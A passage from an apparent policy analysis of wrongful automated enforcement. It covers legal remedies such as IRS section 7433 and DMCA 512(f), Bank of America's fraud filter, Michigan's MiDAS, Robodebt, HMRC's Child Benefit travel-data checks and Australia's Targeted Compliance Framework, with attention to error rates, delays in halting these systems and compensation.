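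Compensating the person wronged would take only $2,000 of the $20,000, so the rest could pay for finding the other nine people.

### Repayment, compensation, fines and personal sanctions

The woman who lost her benefit because of her mother's savings missed $1,600 in payments. Suppose she also paid $400 in late fees and interest. Repayment gives her the $1,600 but leaves the agency no worse off than if it had never suspended her, so it barely deters wrongful suspensions on its own. Compensation adds the $400 and perhaps something for distress. A fine can cost the enforcer more than she lost, but she may receive none of it. A personal sanction, such as losing a bonus or a job, affects the manager who approved the system but gives the woman no money.

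US law has several sanctions of these kinds, most of them weak. Under section 7433 of the tax code, taxpayers can sue the government if an IRS employee disregards tax law while collecting a tax. They can recover their direct economic losses and the costs of the case, up to $1 million for reckless or intentional violations and $100,000 for negligent ones. They must first seek a remedy from the IRS, and they have two years to sue.

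A wrongly seized refund of $1,600 is far below either cap, but for most people it is too little to justify a federal lawsuit. The section covers only collection, so it doesn't help someone who says the IRS miscalculated their tax. A central government fund for court judgments pays any damages, so losing a case does not reduce the IRS's own budget.

Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires private parties to put up security when they want a federal court to restrain an opponent before trial, but it exempts the federal government. The security pays for the opponent's losses if the restraint turns out to be wrongful. This suits enforcement before adjudication well, because whoever gains from acting early carries the risk, and the money is available when the victim needs it.

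An agency could still copy the idea by setting aside $2,000 for each of its first 100 suspensions and paying that sum to anyone a reviewer found it had wrongly suspended. At 31% precision, 69 of those suspensions would be wrong, and managers would see the agency pay out a total of $138,000 while they were deciding whether to expand the program.

### False copyright notices

Under section 512(f) of the copyright code, anyone who knowingly sends a materially false takedown notice owes the losses that result, including legal fees.

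Claims under section 512(f) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act rarely succeed, mainly because it covers only misrepresentations made "knowingly". In 2007, Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, sued. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider whether the law permits a use before they send a notice. But it also held that they are not liable if they honestly believe the use is infringing, even if that belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018.

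Automation makes it even harder to prove that the sender knew a notice was wrong. A program that sends thousands of notices a day has no beliefs about any of them, and possibly nobody at the company running it has watched the video. The losses are also often small. A critic whose review was offline for two weeks may have lost a few dollars in advertising, so even a strong claim may not be worth bringing. Liability for careless notices, with a minimum payment for each, would deter more of them. Studios could check a sample of notices by hand and stop using a program that performs badly, which would answer their objection that they can't check every notice.

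### Bank of America's fraud filter

The 2022 penalties against Bank of America were much larger. The bank distributed unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 states, including California. During the pandemic, thieves took money from many of the cards, while other criminals falsely reported thefts to get more money. In September 2020, the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a customer's theft report matched any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and usually froze the account, which also blocked new benefit payments.

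The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, finds that the bank wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports in this way. The bank had acknowledged in an internal presentation that identifying fraud would require detailed reviews of specific accounts, which it considered "unmanageable" at that volume. Some people went without their benefits for months, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

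Californians generally had to verify their identity through the state's employment department to unfreeze an account. That August, the department answered and resolved only 1% of its calls. Until March 2021, the only exception was for people whose hardship complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. It also had to pay customers the money it had wrongly denied them, give each a lump sum for the time they lacked access, and let them claim more if they could show larger losses. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* estimates this redress at hundreds of millions of dollars.

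Under the order, the bank can't deduct the CFPB's fine from its taxes, claim it on insurance or use it to reduce damages in private lawsuits. It also can't freeze these accounts based on an automated filter alone.

The two fines come to about $1,200 for each wrongful rejection. Whether they deter depends on how they compare with the harm and on the chance of a penalty, rather than on how small they are next to the bank's $2.5 trillion in assets. If the bank had expected only a 50% chance that regulators would act, the fines and redress together should have totaled twice the harm.

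Bank of America may have to pay more. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled that it must face trial on claims by more than 100,000 Californians, according to Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). They can seek punitive damages and triple damages. Triple damages would match the formula if the chance of a penalty were one in three. The bank had asked the court to break up the class action, arguing that new evidence of benefit fraud made a class trial impossible, according to Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*.

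### What Michigan and Australia paid

In December 2014, Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, the automated system that Gilman criticises, to accuse Grant Bauserman of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He objected in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared the accusation void, and it later returned everything it had taken.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Bauserman and others could seek damages for losing property without a hearing. People can now seek damages from Michigan for violating their rights under the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an equally protective remedy exists. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a claim.

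The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. Just over 3,000 of them share the settlement, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. Some of the others had never lost any money. An earlier ruling had excluded everyone whose money the agency first took before March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022).

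About $6.5 million went to lawyers, according to CBS News, leaving an average of roughly $4,500 per class member. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that everyone in the class would get back more than they had lost. Spread over all 40,000 people, the settlement comes to $500 each. That is little to pay for a false accusation of fraud, even though the state had separately refunded money.

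Australia paid much more for Robodebt, in two settlements. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* puts the first, reached in 2020, at A$1.8 billion. Most of that was money the government had wrongly collected or debts it agreed to drop. The settlement covered repayments and interest, according to LSJ's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme*, so it did little to compensate people for going hungry or becoming ill.

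A public inquiry later uncovered new evidence about what ministers and officials had known, and the victims' lawyers appealed against the settlement. The victims' new claim was for misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation for harm, plus up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration. The Federal Court of Australia approved the agreement in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

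About 125,000 people registered for the money, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment is A$3,800. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) had warned that anyone who did not register by March 6, 2026 would get nothing. A judge found in 2021 that the scheme had raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, so fewer than a third of them will receive this compensation.

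In September 2026, Parliament passed a law exempting robodebt compensation payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* and the bill-tracking site OPAX. Without the exemption, compensation for a false benefit debt could have reduced some victims' benefits.

### Suing for negligence

Misfeasance is hard to prove because it depends on what officials knew. Negligence requires only that they failed to take reasonable care, but a court must first accept that they had a legal duty to take it. In *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, Qian (2026) argues that courts should recognise this duty when governments use software to investigate welfare fraud.

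Qian bases the argument on two English cases. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers in charge of young offenders went to bed instead of supervising them, and the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. Giving the boys more freedom was a policy decision, which courts leave to the government, but supervising them was an operational task that the officers had to do with care. Qian applies the same distinction to benefits. Deciding to use software against fraud is policy, but processing people's information and acting on the results is operational.

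In *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972), a council had approved a house with faulty foundations. Lord Denning held that because the council controlled building work, it had a duty to exercise that control carefully. Agencies have even more control over their benefit software, and a single design flaw can affect millions of people. Qian therefore wants the duty to cover design as well as operation. Robodebt's developers, for example, finished each stage before starting the next, which made it hard to revisit earlier decisions when something went wrong.

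Both cases are weak authority today, as Qian acknowledges. Courts now rely less on the line between policy and operations, and the House of Lords later overruled *Dutton* on purely financial losses. Judges also worry that too many claims would deplete public funds. In the first Robodebt settlement, Justice Murphy doubted that the victims could establish a duty of care. Qian replies that courts should give more weight to how vulnerable recipients are and how much they depend on the agency. With a clear duty, agencies would also know what they have to do, which could reduce the risk of litigation.

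The argument about control is persuasive, but Qian underestimates the problem of financial loss. The yacht's owner had a damaged boat, but someone who loses a benefit usually suffers a purely financial loss, the kind negligence law is most reluctant to compensate. Negligence might help a person who became seriously ill after receiving a demand for a debt they didn't owe. It would probably do little for the woman who missed $1,600 and paid $400 in fees. A law that set a fixed payment for each month of wrongful suspension would compensate her faster, without requiring her to prove that anyone was careless.

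### Taxpayers, immunity and timid officials

A bank's fine takes money from its shareholders, who can press for new managers, but taxpayers usually cover the cost when an agency pays. Michigan's legislature appropriated the $20 million for its settlement, as MIRS News reports, and Australia's attorney-general has complained that Robodebt cost taxpayers more than a billion dollars. The people responsible may also have left by the time the agency pays, and a government has little to fear from paying for mistakes it can blame on its rivals. Rowland, announcing the extra A$475 million as attorney-general in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government.

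This objection is weaker against compensation than against fines. The harm exists whether or not the agency pays for it, and compensation only moves the cost from one household to the public. A fine that an agency pays to the Treasury achieves nothing unless it affects a budget or target that someone cares about.

One remedy would be to deduct the harm from the programme's reported savings. In the original example, suspending people a month before a hearing saves $7.2 million and does $39.6 million of harm, so the minister would have to report a net loss of $32.4 million. The charge for this harm shouldn't come out of the staffing budget, because claimants would wait longer to have their calls answered.

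Personal sanctions would avoid the taxpayer problem. Cohen and colleagues want regulators to be able to charge executives, managers and investors who knew about the harm or were indifferent to it. They include middle managers, who often turn a vague target into a harmful design. In a public agency, the same approach would risk punishing a junior official for a minister's decision. It would be fairer to penalise whoever approved the launch without a test or ignored the test results.

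Immunity stops many claims before a court considers the amount of damages. In the United States, people can generally seek damages from the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, as in section 7433. Suing federal officials directly under the Constitution has become nearly impossible since the Supreme Court's decision in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022). Michigan's court, by contrast, allowed people to seek damages directly under the state constitution, and held separately that governmental immunity is no defence to claims like Bauserman's, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. That ruling doesn't help people in other states. Legislatures could remove immunity, but this would expose their own governments to lawsuits.

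Some evidence supports the fear that penalties make officials too cautious. In 1998, Congress required the IRS to dismiss employees for certain kinds of misconduct, such as deliberately failing to get approval for a seizure, and tightened the rules on seizing property. Seizures fell from about 10,000 in 1997 to fewer than 200 in 1999. But much of the fall came before the law could take effect, after Senate hearings about abuses, so public criticism may have mattered as much as the threat of dismissal. The figures also don't show how many of the seizures the IRS didn't make would have been justified.

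More caution would be welcome where the incentives now favour denial, as they did for the former caseworker whom Gilman quotes. Officials become too cautious when the penalty exceeds the harm, as in the last row of the table, or when they are penalised for reasonable mistakes. The law could limit payment to ordinary compensation if the agency had tested its software, kept to a cap and halted promptly when errors appeared. An agency that skipped these precautions would pay the full multiple.

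### Did paying change behaviour?

The evidence is thin, partly because these enforcers stopped before they paid. Bank of America stopped rejecting theft reports on the filter's results alone in June 2021, 13 months before the fines. Michigan ended its automated fraud decisions before it negotiated a settlement, and Robodebt ended in 2019. The prospect of paying may have helped in each case, but publicity and political pressure may have helped too.

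The evidence from Michigan is slightly better. In the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the director of the unemployment agency says that the lawsuit showed the limitations of its computer system, and promises a replacement. But the agency has an interest in appearing reformed, and the system dated from 2010, so it might have needed replacing anyway.

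The record after the Bank of America fines is hard to interpret. *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC ended its order in June 2026. The OCC can end an order because the bank has complied or because the remaining terms are out of date. *CFPB Repeat Offender Enforcement Cases* (Consumer Federation of America, 2025) notes that regulators ordered the bank to pay another $250 million in 2023, for practices such as withholding credit card rewards and opening accounts without consent. Because that case concerned different conduct, it doesn't show whether the earlier fines made the bank more careful about freezing benefits. Random audits of frozen accounts before and after a penalty would be a much better test.

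The threat of a penalty has become less credible. The CFPB has ended several orders early under its new leadership, according to Banking Dive, including one against U.S. Bank over its own unemployment benefit cards. U.S. Bank had already paid a $15 million penalty and made redress payments. Cohen and colleagues describe the CFPB as essentially dismantled. If firms conclude that the chance of a penalty has fallen from one in ten to one in fifty, the penalty for $2,000 of harm would have to rise from $20,000 to $100,000 to deter them as much as before.

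## Does accuracy in a trial survive expansion? Child Benefit in the United Kingdom

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A family generally qualifies if it lives in the UK and is responsible for a child under 16 or an older teenager in full-time education. Until the child turns 16, parents don't have to confirm that they still qualify, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years.

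HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2025–26, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, according to a letter to MPs from its chief executive, Marks (2026). Families who have left the country account for only part of this. Other parents did not report that a teenager had left school or that a child had moved to another household. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC originally put the annual loss from families abroad at £10 million to £30 million but has since called that figure conservative.

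HMRC has looked for these families in three stages, each time comparing its records with travel data from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

| | Pilot, March to December 2024 | First rollout, August to October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights in the past 12 months | Flights in the past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
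| Payroll check before opening a case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payment stopped before the family could reply | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cases opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | About 4,100 by July 27, 2026 |
| Share found ineligible | 61% | 39% | Almost half of the first 650 closed |

### How a holiday can look like emigration

The UK does not record people at the border as they leave, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its records of arrivals. HMRC therefore relied mainly on the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. Someone who booked a trip but was too ill to travel could appear to have left. A family that flew to Paris and came home by train could appear to have stayed there, because the first two stages used only flight data. Some travel records were also wrong or belonged to somebody else.

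Northern Ireland had its own problem because many people there use Dublin airport and nobody routinely checks passports at the land border. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy from Belfast and came home through Dublin. HMRC stopped her benefit and asked for three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records. It also stopped payments to a father who had flown both ways through Heathrow on a five-day holiday in 2023.

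HMRC knew the data had gaps. The Home Office had advised that the data could not establish where someone lived and should only be the starting point for further enquiries.

### What the pilot found

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. Travel records suggested that 4,262 of them had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 cases for reasons such as the claimant's death or a government posting overseas. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and dropped another 527 people who still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 as soon as it opened their cases, and wrote to them to ask for proof of residence.

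It found 2,245 of them ineligible, or 61%. HMRC considered this a strong result because its other Child Benefit checks found fraud or error in about half of cases. But it had also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. The payroll check had identified only about a quarter of the eligible people whom the travel data flagged, partly because it misses people who are self-employed or out of work.

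These results show how a low error rate can still produce many wrong flags. The travel data wrongly flagged only about 1% of the eligible families in the sample, but those families made up 46% of the cases that HMRC investigated. In its equality assessment, HMRC focused on the smaller number, estimating that the checks would catch eligible people amounting to less than 1% of all recipients and that each would face a small administrative burden. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* describes internal documents in which officials called the risk of wrong flags "remote" and "tolerable".

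The pilot also showed that the data worked poorly in Northern Ireland. It flagged 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, later suggested to MPs that the pilot might have included too few Northern Irish cases to reveal the problem (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). This is unconvincing, because if the data had worked as well there as in the UK as a whole, about 70 of the 129 families would have left, and a number as low as 28 would almost never occur by chance. HMRC therefore had enough cases to see the problem if it had looked at Northern Ireland separately.

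### What changed before the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, since a payment may be a pension or come from an employer abroad. HMRC thought this too complicated for the temporary staff. But when the rollout ran into trouble in October, it trained them within weeks to do a simpler version of the check.

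The workshop also approved a longer letter for cases involving travel to most European countries. It had 14 pages, up from six, and more than 70 questions, and HMRC had not tested it.

In a third change, made by accident, the Home Office searched five years of flights instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer search made false flags more likely because it covered more trips for which records could be missing. The father's 2023 holiday, for example, would probably not have appeared in a 12-month search. Some families came under suspicion for absences before their child was born.

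No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and no committee had to approve changes to it. However, a cross-government board had to approve the wider use of the data, and that summer it recommended the expansion based on the pilot's results. HMRC had already decided to drop the early payroll check, but it regarded the check as an internal matter and so did not tell the board.

The missing payroll check explains roughly half of the fall in precision from 61% to 39%. If HMRC had excluded the 5,327 families whom payroll records later cleared, about 50% of the remaining cases in the first rollout would have been ineligible. The longer search probably explains some of the rest. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm by telephone that they still lived in the UK. The National Audit Office agrees that this made eligibility easier to prove, so HMRC may have cleared some people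 who had left.

A pilot tests a whole procedure, including the staff, the letters and the period searched. HMRC kept the data match but changed much of the rest, so it could no longer rely on the pilot's 61% figure.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each decision to suspend a payment. But after a few basic exclusions, travel data that appeared to show an absence was enough for a suspension, so the data match in effect decided the case until the family replied.

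### From the first suspensions to the halt

HMRC began the first rollout by opening about 2,000 cases in seven weeks, then sped up sharply from the middle of September. Families had a month to reply, and by then the month had ended for fewer than half of the first 2,000. If HMRC had paused to investigate 100 of these cases at random, it would probably have found that about 60 of the families were eligible.

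HMRC did monitor telephone calls, but the figures were hard to interpret. In mid-August, weekly calls equalled 10% of open cases. The figure fell to 4% in mid-September, when HMRC had just opened many new cases, and rose to 13% by the start of October. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase.

Families, journalists and MPs drew attention to the problem. The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, was the first to report it, and a local MP, Dáire Hughes, took up the cases of 14 families, according to the BBC's *'Flawed' HMRC system stops hundreds of child benefit payments*. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a written answer from the minister responsible, confirms that HMRC recognised in mid-October that something was wrong and told ministers late that month.

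HMRC opened 5,240 new cases in the week of October 20, more than in any other week. If those cases were typical, about 3,100 of the families were eligible. HMRC kept opening cases until the end of the month. An official authorized to halt suspensions at once could have spared most of those eligible families while colleagues looked for the cause. That autumn, HMRC told The Detail it was confident that most of the suspensions were accurate, which was wrong.

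HMRC made repairs fairly quickly once it began. It restored the payroll check on October 29, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). By mid-November it had used the check to restart 5,327 payments automatically. It backdated the money, apologised, and gave people four more weeks to send evidence. By the end of December it had settled 93% of the cases in which it eventually found the family eligible.

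HMRC can't say how long the average family went without its money. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cited the low total to defend its treatment of claimants. But people could get compensation only if they showed financial loss or distress, so the total is a poor measure of the harm the suspensions did.

### Reconciling the figures

In January 2026, Marks told MPs that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 families as eligible by the end of December, 71% of the total. The National Audit Office later reported 59% as of April. The percentage fell because HMRC found that its earlier figures wrongly included cases it had assessed but never opened, not because families had lost their eligibility, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

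| Eligible families | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17,048 | End of December 2025 | HMRC's original count, which included cases it had never opened |
| 12,800 | End of December 2025 | HMRC's corrected count for the same date |
| 14,156 | April 2026 | 8,829 families confirmed eligible and 5,327 cleared by payroll records |
| 14,400 | July 27, 2026 | Families confirmed eligible after almost all cases had closed |

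When it announced its findings, the National Audit Office also said "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning. That figure seems to cover only the 8,829 in the table. HMRC also suspended payments to the other 5,327 families, so the total including them better measures how many people it wrongly cut off.

HMRC also corrected the number of cases in Northern Ireland from 346 to 826. Of these families, 744 (90%) were eligible. Northern Ireland attracted much of the early publicity, but its cases had little effect on the overall error rate. Excluding them would raise the share of ineligible families only from 39% to 40%.

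The count of ineligible families is less certain than it looks. It rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, while the count of eligible families rose by only 900. Marks had told MPs in January that people whose cases were still open had not responded to letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC therefore seems to have counted many of these families as ineligible because they did not reply.

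Many of these people probably had moved abroad and may never have seen a letter sent to their old UK address. Others may have been ill or moved within the UK. By late July, the number of people counted as ineligible had fallen by about 300 as people asked HMRC to reconsider. HMRC could better estimate how many mistakes remain by checking a random sample of the families who did not reply against school enrolment records.

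### The second rollout

Since March 2026, HMRC has given families a month to send evidence before it suspends their payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. It has restored the early payroll check, shortened its forms and excluded people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. It now uses ferry and train records to help find people who flew out and came home another way.

HMRC also capped new cases at 50 a week and raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. During this period of closer supervision, which it called "hypercare", a separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff telephoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letters.

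By July 27, HMRC had closed about 650 of its 4,100 new cases and found the families ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. In his September letter, Marks compares this favourably with the first rollout's 39%. But the total used to calculate that 39% includes families whom payroll records later cleared, and without them the figure is about 50%. So far, the new process seems no better at finding people who have left than the old one was once its payroll check was restored.

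The final share of ineligible cases in the second rollout may be higher than half as more cases close. At the end of December 2025, HMRC had found only 8% of the first rollout's closed cases ineligible, because people who had left the UK generally took longer to confirm.

The new process is much better for families whom the travel data wrongly flags. They still have to answer a letter, but their payments continue if they answer in time. HMRC did this by changing what happens to payments by default, which did not require more accurate data matching.

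However, HMRC may have expanded too soon. At 50 and then 100 cases a week, it would have opened fewer than 2,000 by late July, so it must have opened cases much faster than that. In late July it had results from only about one case in six, but it has since declared the supervised phase a success and moved to normal operation. A new working group decides when to increase the number of cases. The National Audit Office's list of changes does not include a fixed error rate at which the checks would stop.

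### What the savings are worth

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. It had expected £128 million in the first year, but it opened fewer cases than planned and found fewer ineligible families. The saving comes to about £6,500 for each ineligible family, or more than three years of average payments, so it must include much more than the money HMRC withheld while it investigated.

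Suspending payments before hearing from families contributed very little to that total. Child Benefit averages about £160 a month per family, so paying all 9,300 ineligible families for one more month would have cost about £1.5 million, or 2.5% of the savings. That is about £100 for each of the 14,400 eligible families, who could then have replied before losing any money.

Even at the pilot's higher precision, asking families before suspending payments would have been worthwhile if a wrongful suspension did more than about £250 of harm. A short delay would do less harm than that to some families, but it might do more to a parent who had to borrow for food or spend days collecting documents. HMRC therefore had reason to question immediate suspension even before it expanded the scheme.

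HMRC could also have afforded more safeguards. It expected its residence checks, together with some smaller Child Benefit checks, to save £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually looks for at least £3. Even half those savings would have returned about £7 for every £1. HMRC was short of experienced staff in August 2025, but it could have waited until it had more or opened fewer cases.

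Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC and the Home Office are considering lengthening the search period, which happened by accident in the first rollout. HMRC says it would exclude absences from before a family began to receive the benefit. This would prevent some of the more absurd mistakes, but a longer search would still pick up more cancelled holidays and unrecorded return journeys. HMRC should test it on a small random sample without stopping anyone's payments, because the results so far can't show how accurate it would be.

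## Are failing systems stopped in time? Australia, New Zealand and the United States

HMRC kept opening Child Benefit cases for about two weeks after it recognised that something was wrong. Other agencies have taken much longer to stop. An Australian department went on cancelling jobseekers' payments for almost ten months after lawyers warned it that the cancellations might be unlawful. In New Zealand, a staff member noticed a problem within two days, but it took another 15 weeks to reach the ministry's senior leaders.

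| Case | Earliest date | Stop | Who stopped it | How people were restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: cancelled jobseeker payments | Lawyers' warning, September 2023 | July 4, 2024, almost 10 months later | The head of the department | Repayment after a review of each case, from mid-2025 |
| New Zealand: winter energy payments | Staff query, April 30, 2026 | After August 13, 2026, at least 15 weeks later | The ministry | Arrears, by September 10, 2026 |
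| United States: Medicaid coverage | First removals, April 2023 | Federal order, August 30, 2023, about 5 months later | The federal regulator | Coverage restored by January 2024 |
| United States: foreign students' records | First lawsuits, early April 2025 | April 25, 2025, about 3 weeks later | The government, after dozens of court orders | Records reactivated in bulk |

The Medicaid delay runs from the first removals because the first warning is harder to date, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

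### Australia: a discretion that the software left out

Australians on unemployment benefits generally have to meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system introduced in July 2018, penalises those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules. Most jobseekers deal with a contracted employment service, which can record failures and suspend payments. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the heavier penalties.

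Someone who keeps failing to meet the requirements first loses one week's payment, then two weeks' payment, and then the benefit itself. The benefit is usually cancelled after the eighth failure, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. The person then must apply again and goes unpaid for four weeks.

Until April 2022, the law said officials "must" impose the penalty if a person in the final stage had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to the person's situation. It might not be if, for example, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

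Nobody changed the software, so it cancelled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse, without anyone making the second decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 8, 2022 and July 4, 2024.

The agencies had a chance to catch the mistake a year before the law took effect. In April 2021, Services Australia asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and called it "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Within DEWR, policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed policy staff understood what the new wording required.

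Later checks missed it too. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no assurance that it also tested the software against the law. In its quality checks, Services Australia looked for decisions that legislation didn't support, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

The people affected were often badly placed to challenge what happened to them. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of those using the employment services, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). About a quarter of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

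### Ten months of legal advice

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on July 4, two months before the lawyers finalised their advice.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman leaves open whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But after the March draft, DEWR knew enough to act without delay, and by continuing it left jobseekers to bear the consequences of any mistake.

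The 964 people had 985 cancellations in total because some lost their payment more than once. If the cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 350 came after the first warning, and between 115 and 150 came after the draft advice.

An earlier pause would have been cheap. At that pace, the software cancelled about 37 payments a month, and the people DEWR eventually repaid received about A$1,450 on average. Paying everyone while the lawyers worked would therefore have cost roughly A$53,000 a month. DEWR also had less reason to fear that a pause would be unlawful, since the law no longer required officials to cancel payments.

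DEWR's handling of its other faults shows how much the delay can vary within one organisation.

| Fault | People affected | Found | Fixed or paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors kept people in the penalty stage too long | 1,165 | First error in April 2020 | August and September 2023 |
| Cancellation without considering the person's circumstances | 964 | September 2023 | July 4, 2024 |
| People stayed in the penalty stage after a demerit was removed | 73 | February 2024 | April 2024 |
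| People entered the penalty stage before their assessment was complete | 88 | May 2024 | June 26, 2024 |

DEWR's IT staff found the first of these errors more than three years before the department released a fix. In July 2023, another internal check found that the errors were causing wrongful penalties, and the fixes followed within about two months. Perhaps DEWR did not see the error as urgent until it learned of the penalties. The fixes also caused the fault in the third row, so repairs need testing as much as the original software does.

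### A pause on one penalty at a time

The July pause covered cancellations for persistent failures, under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. It did not cover section 42AM, under which people could lose their benefit if DEWR had suspended it and they didn't get back in touch within four weeks. In late September, DEWR found that the software was counting the four weeks from the wrong date, so people had two fewer days to respond. DEWR paused these cancellations on September 24.

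Another 45 people wrongly had their payments cancelled automatically under section 42AM, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The report does not date these cancellations. Since section 42AM was not paused until September, they probably came after that second pause, which would mean the software kept cancelling payments after the order to stop. In December 2025, the Ombudsman reported that DEWR was still manually holding back cancellations for persistent failures, which works only if staff catch every case.

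DEWR paused other penalties over the following year, as problems came to light, and has since restarted two of them.

| Penalty | Paused | Position after October 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | July 4, 2024 | Still paused |
| Cancellation for not getting back in touch | September 24, 2024 | Resumed |
| Cancellation and a waiting period for losing a job through one's own actions | March 5, 2025 | Still paused |
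| Loss of one or two weeks' payment | March 6, 2025 | Still paused |
| Suspension for refusing a job | July 5, 2025 | Resumed |
| Cancellation for refusing a job | July 5, 2025 | Still paused |
| Suspension for other failures | Never | Continued throughout |

The last row involves by far the most people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Community legal centres join calls for immediate suspension of mutual obligations penalties* reports that DEWR's system suspends payments to 240,000 people every three months. That is about 250 times the number of people who unlawfully lost their benefit in more than two years.

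A suspension usually does less harm, because people get their money in full if they get back in touch in time, but a late payment can still mean missed rent. In a review completed in June 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. Deloitte later had to correct some of the review's references, but DEWR accepted the substance. The welfare council ACOSS called for DEWR to stop the whole framework, including suspensions, but the head of the department had already indicated that she did not intend to.

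The case for a complete halt was strong once Deloitte had reported. DEWR could have continued payments while employment services kept running and contacted people who missed appointments.

DEWR was also slow to tell people. It made no announcement in July 2024. In late November, it briefed the Ombudsman's office and ACOSS. ACOSS then wrote to the minister (*Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2024). The head of the department described the pause publicly in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that they could lose their benefit for their next failure, seven months after DEWR had stopped cancelling benefits for that reason.

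### Repayment by review and by invitation

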